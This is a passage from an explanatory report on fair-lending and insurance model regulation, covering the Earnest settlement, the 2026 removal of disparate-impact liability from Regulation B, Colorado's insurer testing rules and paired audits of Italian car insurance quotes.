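The state alleged that Earnest did not test its models for disparate impact, measure the effect of individual inputs or check its underwriters' decisions for discrimination. Company policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that any new lending criterion met fair-lending rules, but the officer never received a certificate.

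### Denial reasons from a drop-down menu

When Earnest's employees rejected an applicant, they chose one to three reasons for the adverse action notice from a drop-down menu. At various times, the menu lacked some of the educational variables in the models, such as the college's default rate, its rank and the type of degree. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another, so an applicant whose college had lowered the score could receive a notice that gave a different reason.

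Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons for rejections. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had rejected the applicant, without being able to see how it had produced that result.

These failures are simpler than the disagreements FinRegLab measured between explanation tools. Even with a perfect attribution method, a lender would send a false notice if its menu of reasons omitted the correct one.

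### What Earnest must now do

Under the settlement, Earnest must:

- test its lending models and automatic rejection rules for fair-lending problems every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee
- record each model's algorithm, training data, parameters, dates of use and test results
- keep each applicant's data, the model's prediction, the decision, any price offered and, if the applicant took the loan, how it was repaid
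- adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models and that it can check every reason in every denial notice
- stop using college default rates and school rankings in its models
- stop automatically rejecting noncitizens who lack a green card
- never ask applicants for access to their social-media accounts

The company must also review its compliance, report the results to the attorney general and then submit annual reports for three years. The state can demand the underlying data on Massachusetts customers.

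The required records would give an auditor most of the data they need, except applicants' race, which they would have to estimate. But the settlement does not specify a measure of disparity, set a maximum for it, or require Earnest to search for less discriminatory alternatives. If a test finds a disparity, the company must still decide whether the law requires a change. The requirement for interpretable models should make denial notices more accurate, but the disputed scorecard was already interpretable.

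### Examiners who built their own alternatives

Federal examiners had recently gone further in testing models. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of credit-card and auto lenders, including some that used machine learning. The bureau published the report on the last Friday before the change of administration in January 2025, according to a podcast by the law firm Troutman. The report does not name the lenders, and it refers to them in the plural even where a finding concerned only one.

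At the card lenders, examiners found worse approval and pricing outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants. Some of the scoring models contributed to the gaps. The examiners then used open-source software for reducing disparities to build alternative models, keeping each lender's credit strategy and type of learning algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found at least one alternative that seemed able to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well.

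This finding supports the argument that lenders often overlook fairer models of similar accuracy, and it comes from models lenders actually used. But the CFPB published no figures for accuracy or disparity. It did not define "comparable" performance, and Upstart and its monitor had failed to agree on how close in accuracy an alternative must be. It also did not report whether the improvements lasted with new borrowers, and in academic experiments some promising alternatives did worse on them.

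The examiners directed the lenders to search for alternatives themselves, rather than ordering them to adopt these particular models. The lenders had to write down the business need each model served, set a benchmark for meeting it, and record how each alternative affected accuracy and why they chose the model they did. A written benchmark makes it harder for a lender to see a fairer model and only then decide that a small loss of accuracy is unacceptable.

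Some auto lenders' models used more than 1,000 inputs, and the lenders had no adequate process for reviewing inputs before building a model. They kept any input that seemed to improve accuracy, without measuring by how much, even when their own analysis had identified it as one of the best predictors of a protected trait. An input that barely improved accuracy could therefore stay in the model regardless of its effect on disparities. Examiners told the lenders to check whether each input was related to creditworthiness and whether it might be a proxy for a protected trait.

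The auto lenders also had not validated their methods for choosing the reasons in denial notices. After the examinations, they revised their policies and sent reports on their validation efforts to the bureau, which was still reviewing the reports in January 2025.

### The executive order and the new rule

On April 23, 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments. Most opposed the change, but the bureau adopted it as proposed. The final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), appeared on April 22 and took effect on July 21.

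Regulation B now states that the effects test does not apply under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The bureau also deleted its warning to lenders, in a comment on credit scoring, that neutral factors in a score could be challenged under the test. A neutral factor is still unlawful if it functions as a proxy for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied it intending to favor or disfavor people with that trait.

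The intent requirement matters particularly for learned models. Suppose a lender leaves race out of its data, but the algorithm finds a combination of inputs that identifies Black applicants and lowers their scores. Nobody chose that combination, and the lender may not know about it. Under the old rule, a plaintiff could start with the gap in approvals and ask whether the lender had a less discriminatory alternative. Now the plaintiff must show that the lender intended to disadvantage Black applicants. A lender that discovered the combination and kept it might find intent harder to deny than one that never looked, which gives cautious lenders a reason not to test.

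The same rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban now covers only words and images, not decisions about where to advertise or open branches. The bureau acknowledged that lenders might leave some groups out of advertising campaigns. An audit of approval rates would not detect this, because people who never see an offer may never apply.

Banking regulators also changed their guidance on models. On April 17, 2026, they replaced their guidance on how banks should manage the risk that a model is wrong or misused, and withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. On November 4, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a new framework for its examiners.

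### Whether the credit act covers effects

The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the statute. In its 2015 decision on the Fair Housing Act, the Supreme Court said that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset of those who act, and when that interpretation fits the law's purpose. The housing act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the main employment statute forbids acts that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status. ECOA has no such phrase. It forbids creditors to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex or another protected trait, which the bureau reads as a ban on intentional discrimination only.

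Opponents reply that "on the basis of" refers to effects. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court used these words in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact, and that Congress passed ECOA only three years later. The bureau answers that the Court used "on the basis of" and "because of" in *Griggs* with no apparent difference in meaning. This is a good answer because people also use both phrases for deliberate discrimination.

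The opponents have a stronger argument based on another part of the Fair Housing Act, section 805(a), which forbids discrimination in home loans and similar transactions. Like ECOA, it has no language about effects, but the Supreme Court held in the same 2015 decision that it covers disparate impact.

The CFPB replies that section 805 contains other evidence of what Congress meant, an exemption for appraisers who consider factors other than race and the other listed traits. An appraiser who considers the quality of local schools is not acting because of race, so the exemption would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. By contrast, ECOA's exemptions allow conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as using age in a statistically sound credit score, so they would make sense even if the act covered only disparate treatment.

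Opponents note that ECOA requires courts setting punitive damages to consider to what extent a creditor's violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are not. The bureau responds that the provision may distinguish degrees of intent, from recklessness to deliberate harm. Both readings are plausible. The Supreme Court gave little explanation of its ruling on section 805(a), so it is hard to predict how it would treat a similarly worded credit law.

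### The history of the law

The opponents' case is stronger on the history of the law. When Congress extended ECOA to race and other traits in 1976, a Senate committee reported that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices, citing *Griggs* as a guide. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the regulation at the time, added the effects test the following year. In 1994, eight federal agencies agreed that the act covered disparate impact. In 1995 and 1997, Congress considered bills to limit liability to intentional discrimination but passed neither.

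The CFPB does not dispute that the committee report supports the effects test, but it argues that a report cannot add to the text of a statute. It also notes that the Federal Reserve relied only on legislative history and never showed that the statutory text supported the test. The bureau gives little weight to Congress's later inaction. Nine federal appeals courts had accepted disparate impact under the housing act by the time Congress amended it in 1988, but for ECOA the bureau counts two that accepted the theory with little discussion and two that assumed it applied.

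The outcome may depend on how judges weigh text against history. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, they must decide for themselves what a statute means and need not defer to an agency. The bureau cites that case for the principle that a statute has a single best meaning, but the case also leaves courts free to reject the bureau's view of that meaning.

### Fears of racial balancing

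The bureau also raised a constitutional concern. It argued that lenders who fear liability have to examine the racial results of their policies and change the policies in response, which might push them to treat similar people differently by race. The bureau did not decide whether disparate-impact liability under ECOA is unconstitutional, but said its interpretation avoids the question.

The National Fair Housing Alliance objected that the bureau gave no example of racial balancing from five decades of the effects test. The group described changes lenders had made to comply, such as revising how they treat nontaxable income or applicants with criminal records. It also noted the Supreme Court's 2015 statement that limits on disparate-impact claims avoid serious constitutional problems.

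The concern is weaker when a lender uses race only to compare finished models. But the alliance also overstated its case when it said that removing unjustified barriers benefits all borrowers and disadvantages nobody. That may be true when a lender drops a needless requirement, but it isn't always true when a lender replaces a whole model.

The two sides also disagree about innovation. America's Credit Unions' *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers* argues that removing the effects test will reduce uncertainty and avoid deterring innovative programs. The CFPB added that disparate-impact liability could burden developers of AI models that might expand credit. The Innovation Council, a trade group whose members include Upstart, had told the bureau that such liability was part of a "pro-innovation framework" and could lower prices. Upstart could support the legal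 theory and still dispute what it required of the company, as it had with its monitor.

### Two lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026, together with a California nonprofit and two companies that test lending models. Besides their ECOA arguments, the plaintiffs objected to how the bureau made the rule. It had allowed 32 days for comments, including Thanksgiving, and had not convened a small-business panel. They also argued that the bureau had failed to properly analyze the rule's costs and that its acting director, Russell Vought, had no lawful authority to issue rules.

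NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* notes that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considered the case. The paper also lists Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart, among the plaintiffs' lawyers.

*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups filed a second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. Their lawyers come from the National Consumer Law Center and the Legal Defense Fund, which had negotiated the monitoring agreement with Upstart. The plaintiffs challenge the end of the effects test, the narrower ban on discouragement and new limits on special purpose credit programs, which let lenders direct credit to disadvantaged groups. For-profit lenders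 can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programs.

### The laws that still apply

Disparate-impact claims remain available for mortgages and other home loans under the Fair Housing Act. On January 14, 2026, the federal housing department proposed repealing its regulation on these claims. A repeal would remove the department's rules for proving a claim, but it could not overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing such claims. Enforcement may still weaken. According to Good Morning America, the National Fair Housing Alliance said the administration had proposed ending funding for a program that supports nonprofit fair-housing groups.

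State law is the main remaining basis for disparate-impact claims over credit cards, car loans and personal loans. NCLC reports that every state except Mississippi has a law against credit discrimination, though some of these laws may not cover disparate impact. It counts California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong protections. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that a disparate impact may violate state law. In May 2026, Maryland added protection against policies with a discriminatory effect to its fair-housing laws.

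The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that Earnest's use of the college default rate violated ECOA and therefore also violated the state's consumer-protection act. A court that accepted the CFPB's new interpretation of ECOA would probably reject that argument. But the attorney general also alleged that the practice was unfair and deceptive under the state act itself, and that claim could survive because it doesn't depend on ECOA. The complaint about inaccurate denial notices is more likely to survive, because the new rule leaves in place the federal requirement to give specific reasons for a denial.

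### Whether lenders still test

The two model-testing companies in the May lawsuit, BLDS and SolasAI, say they have lost work because lenders are buying fewer such services or none. The companies know how much work they have lost, but they have to show that the rule harmed them in order to sue, and the complaint's summary of the harm gives no figures. Two firms' losses cannot show how many lenders have stopped testing, since some may have moved the work to their own staff.

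Other lenders have reasons to keep testing for disparate impact. One commenter told the CFPB that the rule was unlikely to change banks' compliance programs much, because states and private plaintiffs could still bring disparate-impact claims. A national lender could also find it impractical to test only its loans in states with strict laws, since the same model may score applicants everywhere.

According to the National Fair Housing Alliance, comments from the Consumer Bankers Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce reflected a fear that the bureau would treat voluntary efforts to reduce disparities as unlawful disparate treatment. Several commenters asked the bureau to confirm that lenders could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. The bureau declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority to advise on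 other federal and state laws.

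## Colorado's testing rules for insurers

Colorado set out to create something similar to the effects test in credit for insurance nearly four years before the federal government began to abandon that test. The governor signed SB 21-169 on July 6, 2021, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021). The law directed the state's insurance commissioner to write rules under which insurers could show that they had tested their models. Five years later, Colorado had detailed rules on how insurers must manage their models but no rule on how to test them.

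### What the law forbids

The law covers marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims handling. It applies to "external consumer data", which includes credit scores, social-media habits, purchases, home ownership, education and court records. Insurers may not use such data, or a model built on them, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, ethnicity, national origin, color, disability, religion, sex, gender identity or expression, or sexual orientation. Title insurance, surety bonds and most commercial policies are exempt.

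Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169*, unfair discrimination includes the use of external data or a model that meets three conditions:

- the data or model correlates with a protected trait
- its use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait
- the outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs

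Under the older actuarial standard, an insurer only has to show that its prices match expected costs. Suppose an external score raises Black customers' premiums to 12 percent above white customers' on average, while their expected claims are only 8 percent higher. A traditional review checks the score against the claims of all customers together, so it may miss this gap. Colorado's definition requires a comparison between groups. On its most natural reading, it allows the 8 points that match expected claims but prohibits the other 4.

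A full disparate-impact standard, like the one in credit law before 2026, could also cover the 8 points if another score predicted claims equally well with a smaller gap. The Colorado law is more lenient than the old credit rule because it does not mention less discriminatory alternatives, but it is stricter than the actuarial standard.

How much stricter Colorado's law is depends on the meaning of "reasonable correlation", which the law does not define. In the Federal Trade Commission's study of car insurance, credit-based scores raised Black drivers' predicted cost, but only about a ninth of the increase came from the scores acting as a proxy for race. If Colorado's law prohibits only the part of such an increase that claims do not justify, it might prohibit little more than that ninth.

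### The governance rule

The Colorado Division of Insurance began with life insurance and divided the work into a rule on governance and a rule on testing. It proposed the governance rule in February 2023. The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, called the draft "extremely prescriptive" and unworkable, as Morelli reported in *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*. The division adopted a version of the rule that September, and it took effect on November 14.

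On August 20, 2025, the regulator extended the rule to car and health insurers, with effect from October 15, as InsureReinsure reported. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers that use external data to:

- put the board of directors or one of its committees in charge of overseeing the models
- keep an inventory of all external data and models, with version numbers and reasons for any material change
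- monitor whether each model's performance deteriorates over time
- give people enough information to act on an adverse decision
- take responsibility for data and models that they buy from vendors

For car insurers, external data include telematics, such as a record of how someone drives. For health insurers, external data do not include medical records. When a model informs a health insurer's decision to refuse treatment, a doctor or other provider must take ultimate responsibility for that decision.

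Life insurers have had to report on their compliance every December since 2024. Car and health insurers filed progress reports in December 2025, and their first annual compliance reports were due on July 1, 2026. The report may be no longer than ten pages. An officer must sign it, or the company must submit a plan to correct its failings. An insurer that uses no external data only has to certify that fact.

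The governance rule covers only race, although the law lists many other traits. *Protecting consumers* (2024), an article by the actuarial consulting firm Milliman, explains that insurers can estimate race from data they already have. That is a practical reason to start with race, but it does not explain why the rule leaves out sex, which life insurers normally record.

The amendment also narrowed the duty to correct unfair discrimination. As Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) notes, the duty now covers discrimination "detected through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division". Until the regulator establishes those requirements, nothing can trigger the duty, although the law itself still forbids the discrimination.

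### The draft test for life insurers

The regulator published a draft of the testing rule on September 27, 2023, and held a hearing three weeks later, according to Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023). The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* sets out four steps:

1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race with a version of BISG that also uses first names. The categories are Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and white.
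2. It fits a logistic regression to its approvals and refusals. The regression includes estimated race and may include five controls: policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. If a group's approval rate differs from that of white applicants with a p-value below 0.05, and by at least 5 percentage points, the insurer goes on to step 4.
3. It fits a linear regression to the premium per $1,000 of cover, with the same controls. If the difference from white customers is statistically significant and the group's premium is at least 5 percent above the average for all policies, the insurer also goes on to step 4.
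4. It looks for the variables responsible by fitting a regression with every underwriting variable, then fitting it again with estimated race added. If the coefficient of any external variable changes, the insurer must immediately take reasonable steps to correct the problem.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Logistic regression works with odds, so the insurer has to convert the coefficients into percentage-point differences, which statisticians call marginal effects. Suppose a life insurer approves 90 percent of white applicants, which is odds of 9 to 1. A coefficient of −0.61 for Black applicants multiplies those odds by 0.54, giving 4.9 to 1, or an approval rate of 83 percent. The marginal effect is therefore −7 percentage points.

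This invented insurer has 8,000 white applicants, and the groups are alike on the five controls.

| Group | Applicants | Difference in approval rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 1,000 | −3 points | 0.007 | Significant but under 5 points, so testing stops |
| Black | 800 | −7 points | Below 0.001 | Insurer must test single variables |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 200 | +1 point | 0.6 | Not significant, so testing stops |

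If every group had a tenth as many applicants, the 7-point difference for Black applicants would have a p-value of about 0.11, and testing would stop there too.

The same insurer charges $1.50 a year per $1,000 of coverage and adds $0.50 for customers who rent their homes. Suppose 60 percent of Black customers rent, compared with 20 percent of white customers. Black customers then pay an average of $1.80 and white customers $1.60, a difference of $100 a year on a $500,000 policy. Leaving other groups aside, the average for all customers is about $1.62. Black customers pay 11 percent more than that, so the insurer must test its pricing variables as well.

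### Flaws in the test of single variables

The last step resembles the Federal Trade Commission's method, which also compared a model fitted with race to one fitted without it. But the commission modelled claims, while Colorado's draft test models the insurer's own decisions, so it can miss the variable that causes a gap.

In the example, renting adds $0.50 to the premium, so a regression of premiums on renting gives a coefficient of exactly 0.50. Adding race to the regression leaves that coefficient unchanged and gives race a coefficient of zero, because the pricing formula does not use race and the regression includes everything the formula uses. The insurer passes, although the charge for renting accounts for the entire gap. To find out whether renting predicts deaths or is only a proxy for race, the insurer would have to run the same regressions with deaths as the outcome instead of premiums.

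A harmless variable can also fail the test. Suppose equal numbers of Black and white applicants apply, court records are equally common in both groups, and a court record multiplies the odds of refusal by 4 in each. Suppose also that Black applicants are refused more often than white applicants with the same record, because underwriters consider something missing from the data.

| | Refused without a court record | Refused with one | Effect on the odds |
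|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 10% | 31% | × 4 |
| Black applicants | 20% | 50% | × 4 |
| Both together | 15% | 40% | × 3.84 |

The coefficient for a court record, which is the logarithm of its effect on the odds, is 1.35 in the regression without race and 1.39 in the one with race. Court records are equally common in both groups, so they cannot indicate race here. The coefficient changes only because of how odds average across the groups. But under the draft, any difference between the two coefficients makes a variable "unfairly discriminatory".

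A complicated model is particularly likely to fail this way because a simple regression cannot reproduce its decisions exactly. In a letter to the regulator, the American Academy of Actuaries (2023) made the general point that adding variables to a regression often changes the coefficients of those already in it. The Academy offered to help set a threshold but did not propose one.

Setting a minimum size for the change would keep the test from flagging some harmless variables, but it would not help it detect the charge for renting. The draft also has no step that compares premiums or refusals with deaths, so it does not test for the law's third condition, that the harm to a group must exceed what losses and costs can justify.

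### Errors in estimated race

The actuaries supported testing in principle but objected that different ways of estimating race could lead to different conclusions. For example, an insurer might use the 2010 or the 2020 census, and might assign each person to one group or use probabilities. Milliman notes that several commenters found the draft unclear on whether to assign groups or use probabilities. The regulator had decided that estimating race from names and addresses was good enough for testing, even though it cannot reliably identify everyone's race.

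The choice could decide whether an insurer passes. Suppose an insurer has two pools of applicants, one 80 percent Black and the other 20 percent, like the two districts in the earlier BISG example, and approves Black applicants 8 percentage points less often than white ones in both. If it counts everyone in the first pool as Black and everyone in the second as white, the measured gap is (0.8 − 0.2) × 8 = 4.8 points, and testing stops. A regression on the race probabilities would recover the full 8 points. But if approval rates differed between the pools but not by race within them, that regression would exaggerate the gap between Black and white applicants.

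The actuaries also criticised the reliance on p-values, which tend to be small in large samples and unreliable in small ones. The draft addresses the large-sample problem by requiring a difference of at least 5 points or 5 percent, but it has no safeguard for small samples, so a small insurer could pass simply because it has few minority applicants.

### The choice of controls

The American Academy of Actuaries asked why the first two regressions could not control for health history, a traditional factor in life insurance. Suppose an insurer refuses 60 percent of applicants with a serious heart condition and 5 percent of everyone else, regardless of race. If 20 percent of Black applicants and 10 percent of white applicants have the condition, their refusal rates are 16 and 10.5 percent. The 5.5-point gap triggers the test of single variables, even though external data did not contribute to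 it.

Leaving health history out of a first screen is defensible because the final step includes traditional factors. Each added control can also hide part of a disparity, which was a risk in the Apple Card investigation too. An insurer could reasonably report the gap with and without health history, so that the regulator could see how much of the gap health accounts for.

Trade groups objected that rules written for life insurance would fit car insurance poorly. According to Milliman, they argued that traffic violations and where a car is kept are long-accepted rating factors, but could count as external data under a definition written for life insurers. They also asked the regulator to introduce the governance and testing rules together, so that insurers would not have to test without instructions. The Consumer Federation of America and the Center for Economic Justice wanted the life insurance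 framework applied to car insurers with almost no changes. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) had welcomed the law when it passed because insurers would have to prove that their pricing did not discriminate against good drivers.

### Cross-subsidy

The general case for actuarial pricing is that any other rule makes some customers pay for others. Suppose 1,000 drivers cost an insurer $200 a year each and another 1,000 cost $320. If the insurer has to charge them all the same price, it needs $260 from each, which is $60 more than the cheaper drivers cost. If half of the cheaper drivers leave for a competitor, the average cost of the remaining drivers rises to $280, and the price has to rise with it.

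This argument is weaker against Colorado's law than against a ban on credit scores. The law allows differences between groups when losses justify them, and it requires the commissioner to consider whether the rules could threaten insurers' solvency. If an insurer overcharges a group relative to its claims, removing the overcharge ends a subsidy from that group to everyone else. The argument is stronger against the draft test, which does not take deaths into account and so could force an insurer to drop a variable that predicts them accurately.

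### A waiver instead of results

The draft would have required the first test reports by April 1, 2024, but the regulator did not adopt it. The governance rule meanwhile required life insurers to describe their tests in their annual reports, so the insurers asked what to write. In October 2024, the regulator waived the requirement for that year. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) extended the waiver to the December 2025 reports and required later reports to include the tests.

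The regulator changed that position on June 10, 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers life, car and health insurers and lasts until the regulator adopts a testing rule for each type of insurance. Car insurers had warned of roughly this situation.

Insurers have therefore not had to report any test results. If they eventually do, the public may see little of them, because the law treats insurers' filings as trade secrets, exempts them from open-records requests and subpoenas, and bars their use as evidence in private lawsuits. Without an insurer's consent, the commissioner may publish only combined or anonymized data. The law also required the regulator to tell legislators each year about any changes in insurance rates caused by the law's prohibitions, but that requirement expired on July 1, 2025.

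### New York's less prescriptive test

New York's 2019 letter to life insurers left them to work out how to test for bias. On July 11, 2024, the state's Department of Financial Services gave more detailed guidance in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which covers external data and AI in underwriting and pricing across the main types of insurance. The department asks insurers to check for disproportionate adverse effects on protected classes. If they find any, they should establish whether there is a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and then search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would still meet their business needs.

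These are essentially the three steps of a disparate-impact case in credit. The letter suggests several measures, including the adverse impact ratio and the standardized mean difference, but sets no thresholds. In New York, the insurer that charges renters more would have to explain why renting matters to life expectancy, then look for a variable that predicts deaths just as well but produces a smaller gap. Colorado's draft would have let it stop after comparing two coefficients. But New York gives insurers more freedom to choose a favorable measure and decide that a gap is too small to matter, so the test's strength depends on how closely examiners check those choices.

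### The commissioners' questionnaire

Most states have chosen a lighter approach. In 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates state regulators, issued a model bulletin that asks insurers to adopt a written program for governing AI. The website Shadow AI Watch counted 25 states that had adopted the bulletin by early April 2026. It also noted that the bulletin recommends testing for bias, but that nearly a third of health insurers in an earlier NAIC survey did not regularly test for it. A magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society described Colorado's rules as more prescriptive than the bulletin and backed by stronger enforcement. *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* (Hilton, 2025) reported that regulators were divided in October 2025 over whether to go further and draft a model law.

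The commissioners have also developed a questionnaire for examiners, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Its four parts cover how much AI an insurer uses, how the insurer governs it, how its high-risk models work and what data they use. Twelve states, including Colorado, Connecticut and California, began piloting it in March 2026 (Mondaq, *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI systems evaluation tool*). Trade groups had heavily criticised the plan (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). At a February meeting, the commissioners discussed wording to clarify that the governance section was not meant to create new requirements (NAIC minutes, 2026).

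Some states used the questionnaire in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it out separately. The trial was due to run through September, with a final version ready for adoption at the association's fall meeting. The NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a staff summary of the revisions, lists new requests for an inventory of models and for information on how well insurers can explain them. Examiners can also ask whether a model uses data on race or ethnicity. But an insurer that never records race can truthfully answer no, even if its prices differ by race. An examiner would have to compare outcomes to find that difference, and the questionnaire does not require this comparison.

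Written answers may also reveal little about how an insurer behaves. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the commissioners in August 2026 that insurers' most consistent answer to questions about governance was that a human was in the loop, according to minutes published by the NAIC (2026). Imsirovic had seen little documentation, however, and suggested asking for an example of a person challenging or changing a model's result. For models that predict risk, Imsirovic suggested that examiners look for evidence that monitoring had led the company to act.

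Connecticut, one of the trial states, has since proposed its own rules. Rodriguez (2026) reported on December 4, in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, that the rules would require insurers to keep testing their AI and be able to halt actions it was not authorized to take.

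## Car insurance prices tested from outside

Colorado's insurers have not had to report any test results, but anyone can ask an insurer for a quote. Researchers, journalists and charities have used quotes and public data to test car insurance prices without access to the models behind them.

In 2002, Udo Enwerenezor, who has Italian and Nigerian nationality, tested an Italian car insurer by phoning twice and giving a different nationality each time. He recalls in AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace* that the price changed.

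### What a paired test can detect

In a paired test, the tester requests two quotes, changing one trait of the applicant and keeping every other answer the same. If the prices differ by more than they would for two identical requests, the trait affected the price. This holds however complicated the model is. Researchers have since used the same method on language models that assess loan applications.

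The test misses proxies because the tester holds them constant along with everything else. Suppose 70 percent of a city's foreign-born drivers live in the east, compared with 20 percent of its native-born drivers. Insurer A charges drivers born abroad €75 more. Insurer B ignores birthplace but charges drivers in the east €150 more.

| | Average extra cost to foreign-born drivers | Same driver, born abroad instead of in Italy | Same driver, living in the east instead of the west |
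|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer A | €75 | €75 | €0 |
| Insurer B | €75 | €0 | €150 |

On average, foreign-born drivers pay the same surcharge at both companies, but a paired test of birthplace detects only insurer A's. Comparing quotes across areas reveals insurer B's. But insurer B can reply that cars in the east cost €150 more a year in claims, and a tester who has only quotes cannot check whether that is true.

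### Birthplace in Italian quotes

Italian authorities had asked insurers to stop basing prices on nationality years before anyone tested prices on a large scale. *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (Fabris, Mishler and colleagues, 2021) begins its history with a Tunisian citizen who had lived in Italy since 1992 and sued an insurer in 2010 over a 30 percent surcharge for citizenship. During the investigation that followed, one company said it used birthplace as a proxy for the country where a driver had learned to drive. The national anti-discrimination office recommended in 2012 that insurers charge Italians and foreigners the same premiums, and the insurance regulator asked them in 2014 to ignore country of birth, but neither request was binding.

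Fabris and colleagues tested whether insurers had complied. They invented 2,160 drivers by combining two sexes and six birthplaces with various ages, home cities, cars, mileages and claims records. This produced 180 sets of 12 drivers who differed only in sex or birthplace. Over 17 days in July 2020, they entered the drivers on a popular comparison website and collected 19,608 quotes from nine companies. They requested quotes for the drivers in each set one after another, in random order, so that a general price change during the month would not look like discrimination. They then repeated the first request to see how much the price varied for an identical driver, although a design mistake limited these repeats to 71 sets.

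The table gives the median price difference within pairs.

| Difference between the two drivers | Cheapest quote | Average of five cheapest | Pairs within €5 (five cheapest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Ghana instead of Milan | +€57 | +€84 | 5% |
| Born in Laos instead of Milan | +€56 | +€78 | 6% |
| Born in Naples instead of Milan | +€27 | +€53 | 6% |
| Born in Romania instead of Milan | +€17 | +€39 | 9% |
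| Born in Rome instead of Milan | +€10 | +€7 | 5% |
| Female instead of male | €0 | €0 | 39% |
| None (identical requests) | €0 | €0 | 89% |

The surcharge for drivers born in Laos is the most revealing. Only 69 citizens of Laos lived in Italy, so an insurer could hardly have learned from its own claims that these drivers were worse. The researchers suspect that the surcharge came from a subjective choice, perhaps an inadvertent one.

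To check that the comparison website was not causing the price differences, the researchers requested 288 quotes directly from one company in December 2020. Drivers born in Ghana and drivers born in Laos both paid a median of €213 more than drivers born in Milan, and the surcharge was over €1,100 for about one pair in twenty. The identical medians suggest that the company put the two countries in one category. Its form asked when the driver had arrived in Italy, and the researchers entered a year when the driver was still too young for a license. The company therefore couldn't defend the surcharge as a guess about where the driver had learned to drive.

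Four of the nine companies did not appear to use birthplace or sex, which makes it hard for the others to argue that they need to.

The audit's invented drivers were all 32 or younger, single, employed and childless, and the researchers did not weight them to match Italy's real drivers. So the €84 for Ghana does not estimate what Ghanaian-born drivers overpay on average. The researchers did not need claims data, because the regulator had asked insurers to ignore country of birth even if it predicted claims.

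### Sex after the European ban

In 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats, the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers could not use sex to set premiums. EU guidelines still allow insurers to ask for a customer's sex and to use other variables that correlate with it, if they can justify doing so. An insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, for example, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars. A paired test suits this rule well because the rule bans direct use of sex but allows many proxies.

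The Italian audit found no systematic advantage for either sex, but changing the driver's sex often changed the price. When the researchers averaged the five cheapest quotes, 61 percent of male-female pairs differed by more than €5, compared with 11 percent of pairs of identical requests. In the middle 90 percent of male-female pairs, the difference ranged from €173 in the woman's favor to €187 in the man's.

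These differences do not prove that insurers put sex into their pricing formulas. In the pairs where the woman's cheapest quote was worst relative to the man's, the insurer that gave the man his cheapest quote was missing from the woman's results 84 percent of the time. That insurer may have declined to quote, or the website may have failed to show its quote. Even identical requests returned one quote more or fewer 17 percent of the time. On the single company's own website, quotes were within €5 of each other in 80 percent of the pairs that differed only by sex, and most of the larger gaps were still small.

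Missing quotes also matter because Italian insurers must offer the compulsory cover to every driver. Drivers aged 18 saw 7.1 quotes on average, and those aged 32 saw 9.8. In about a quarter of the pairs that differed only in these ages, the cheapest company for the older driver did not appear for the younger one. An auditor who compares only prices would overlook the missing quotes.

### Insurers' replies and a second audit

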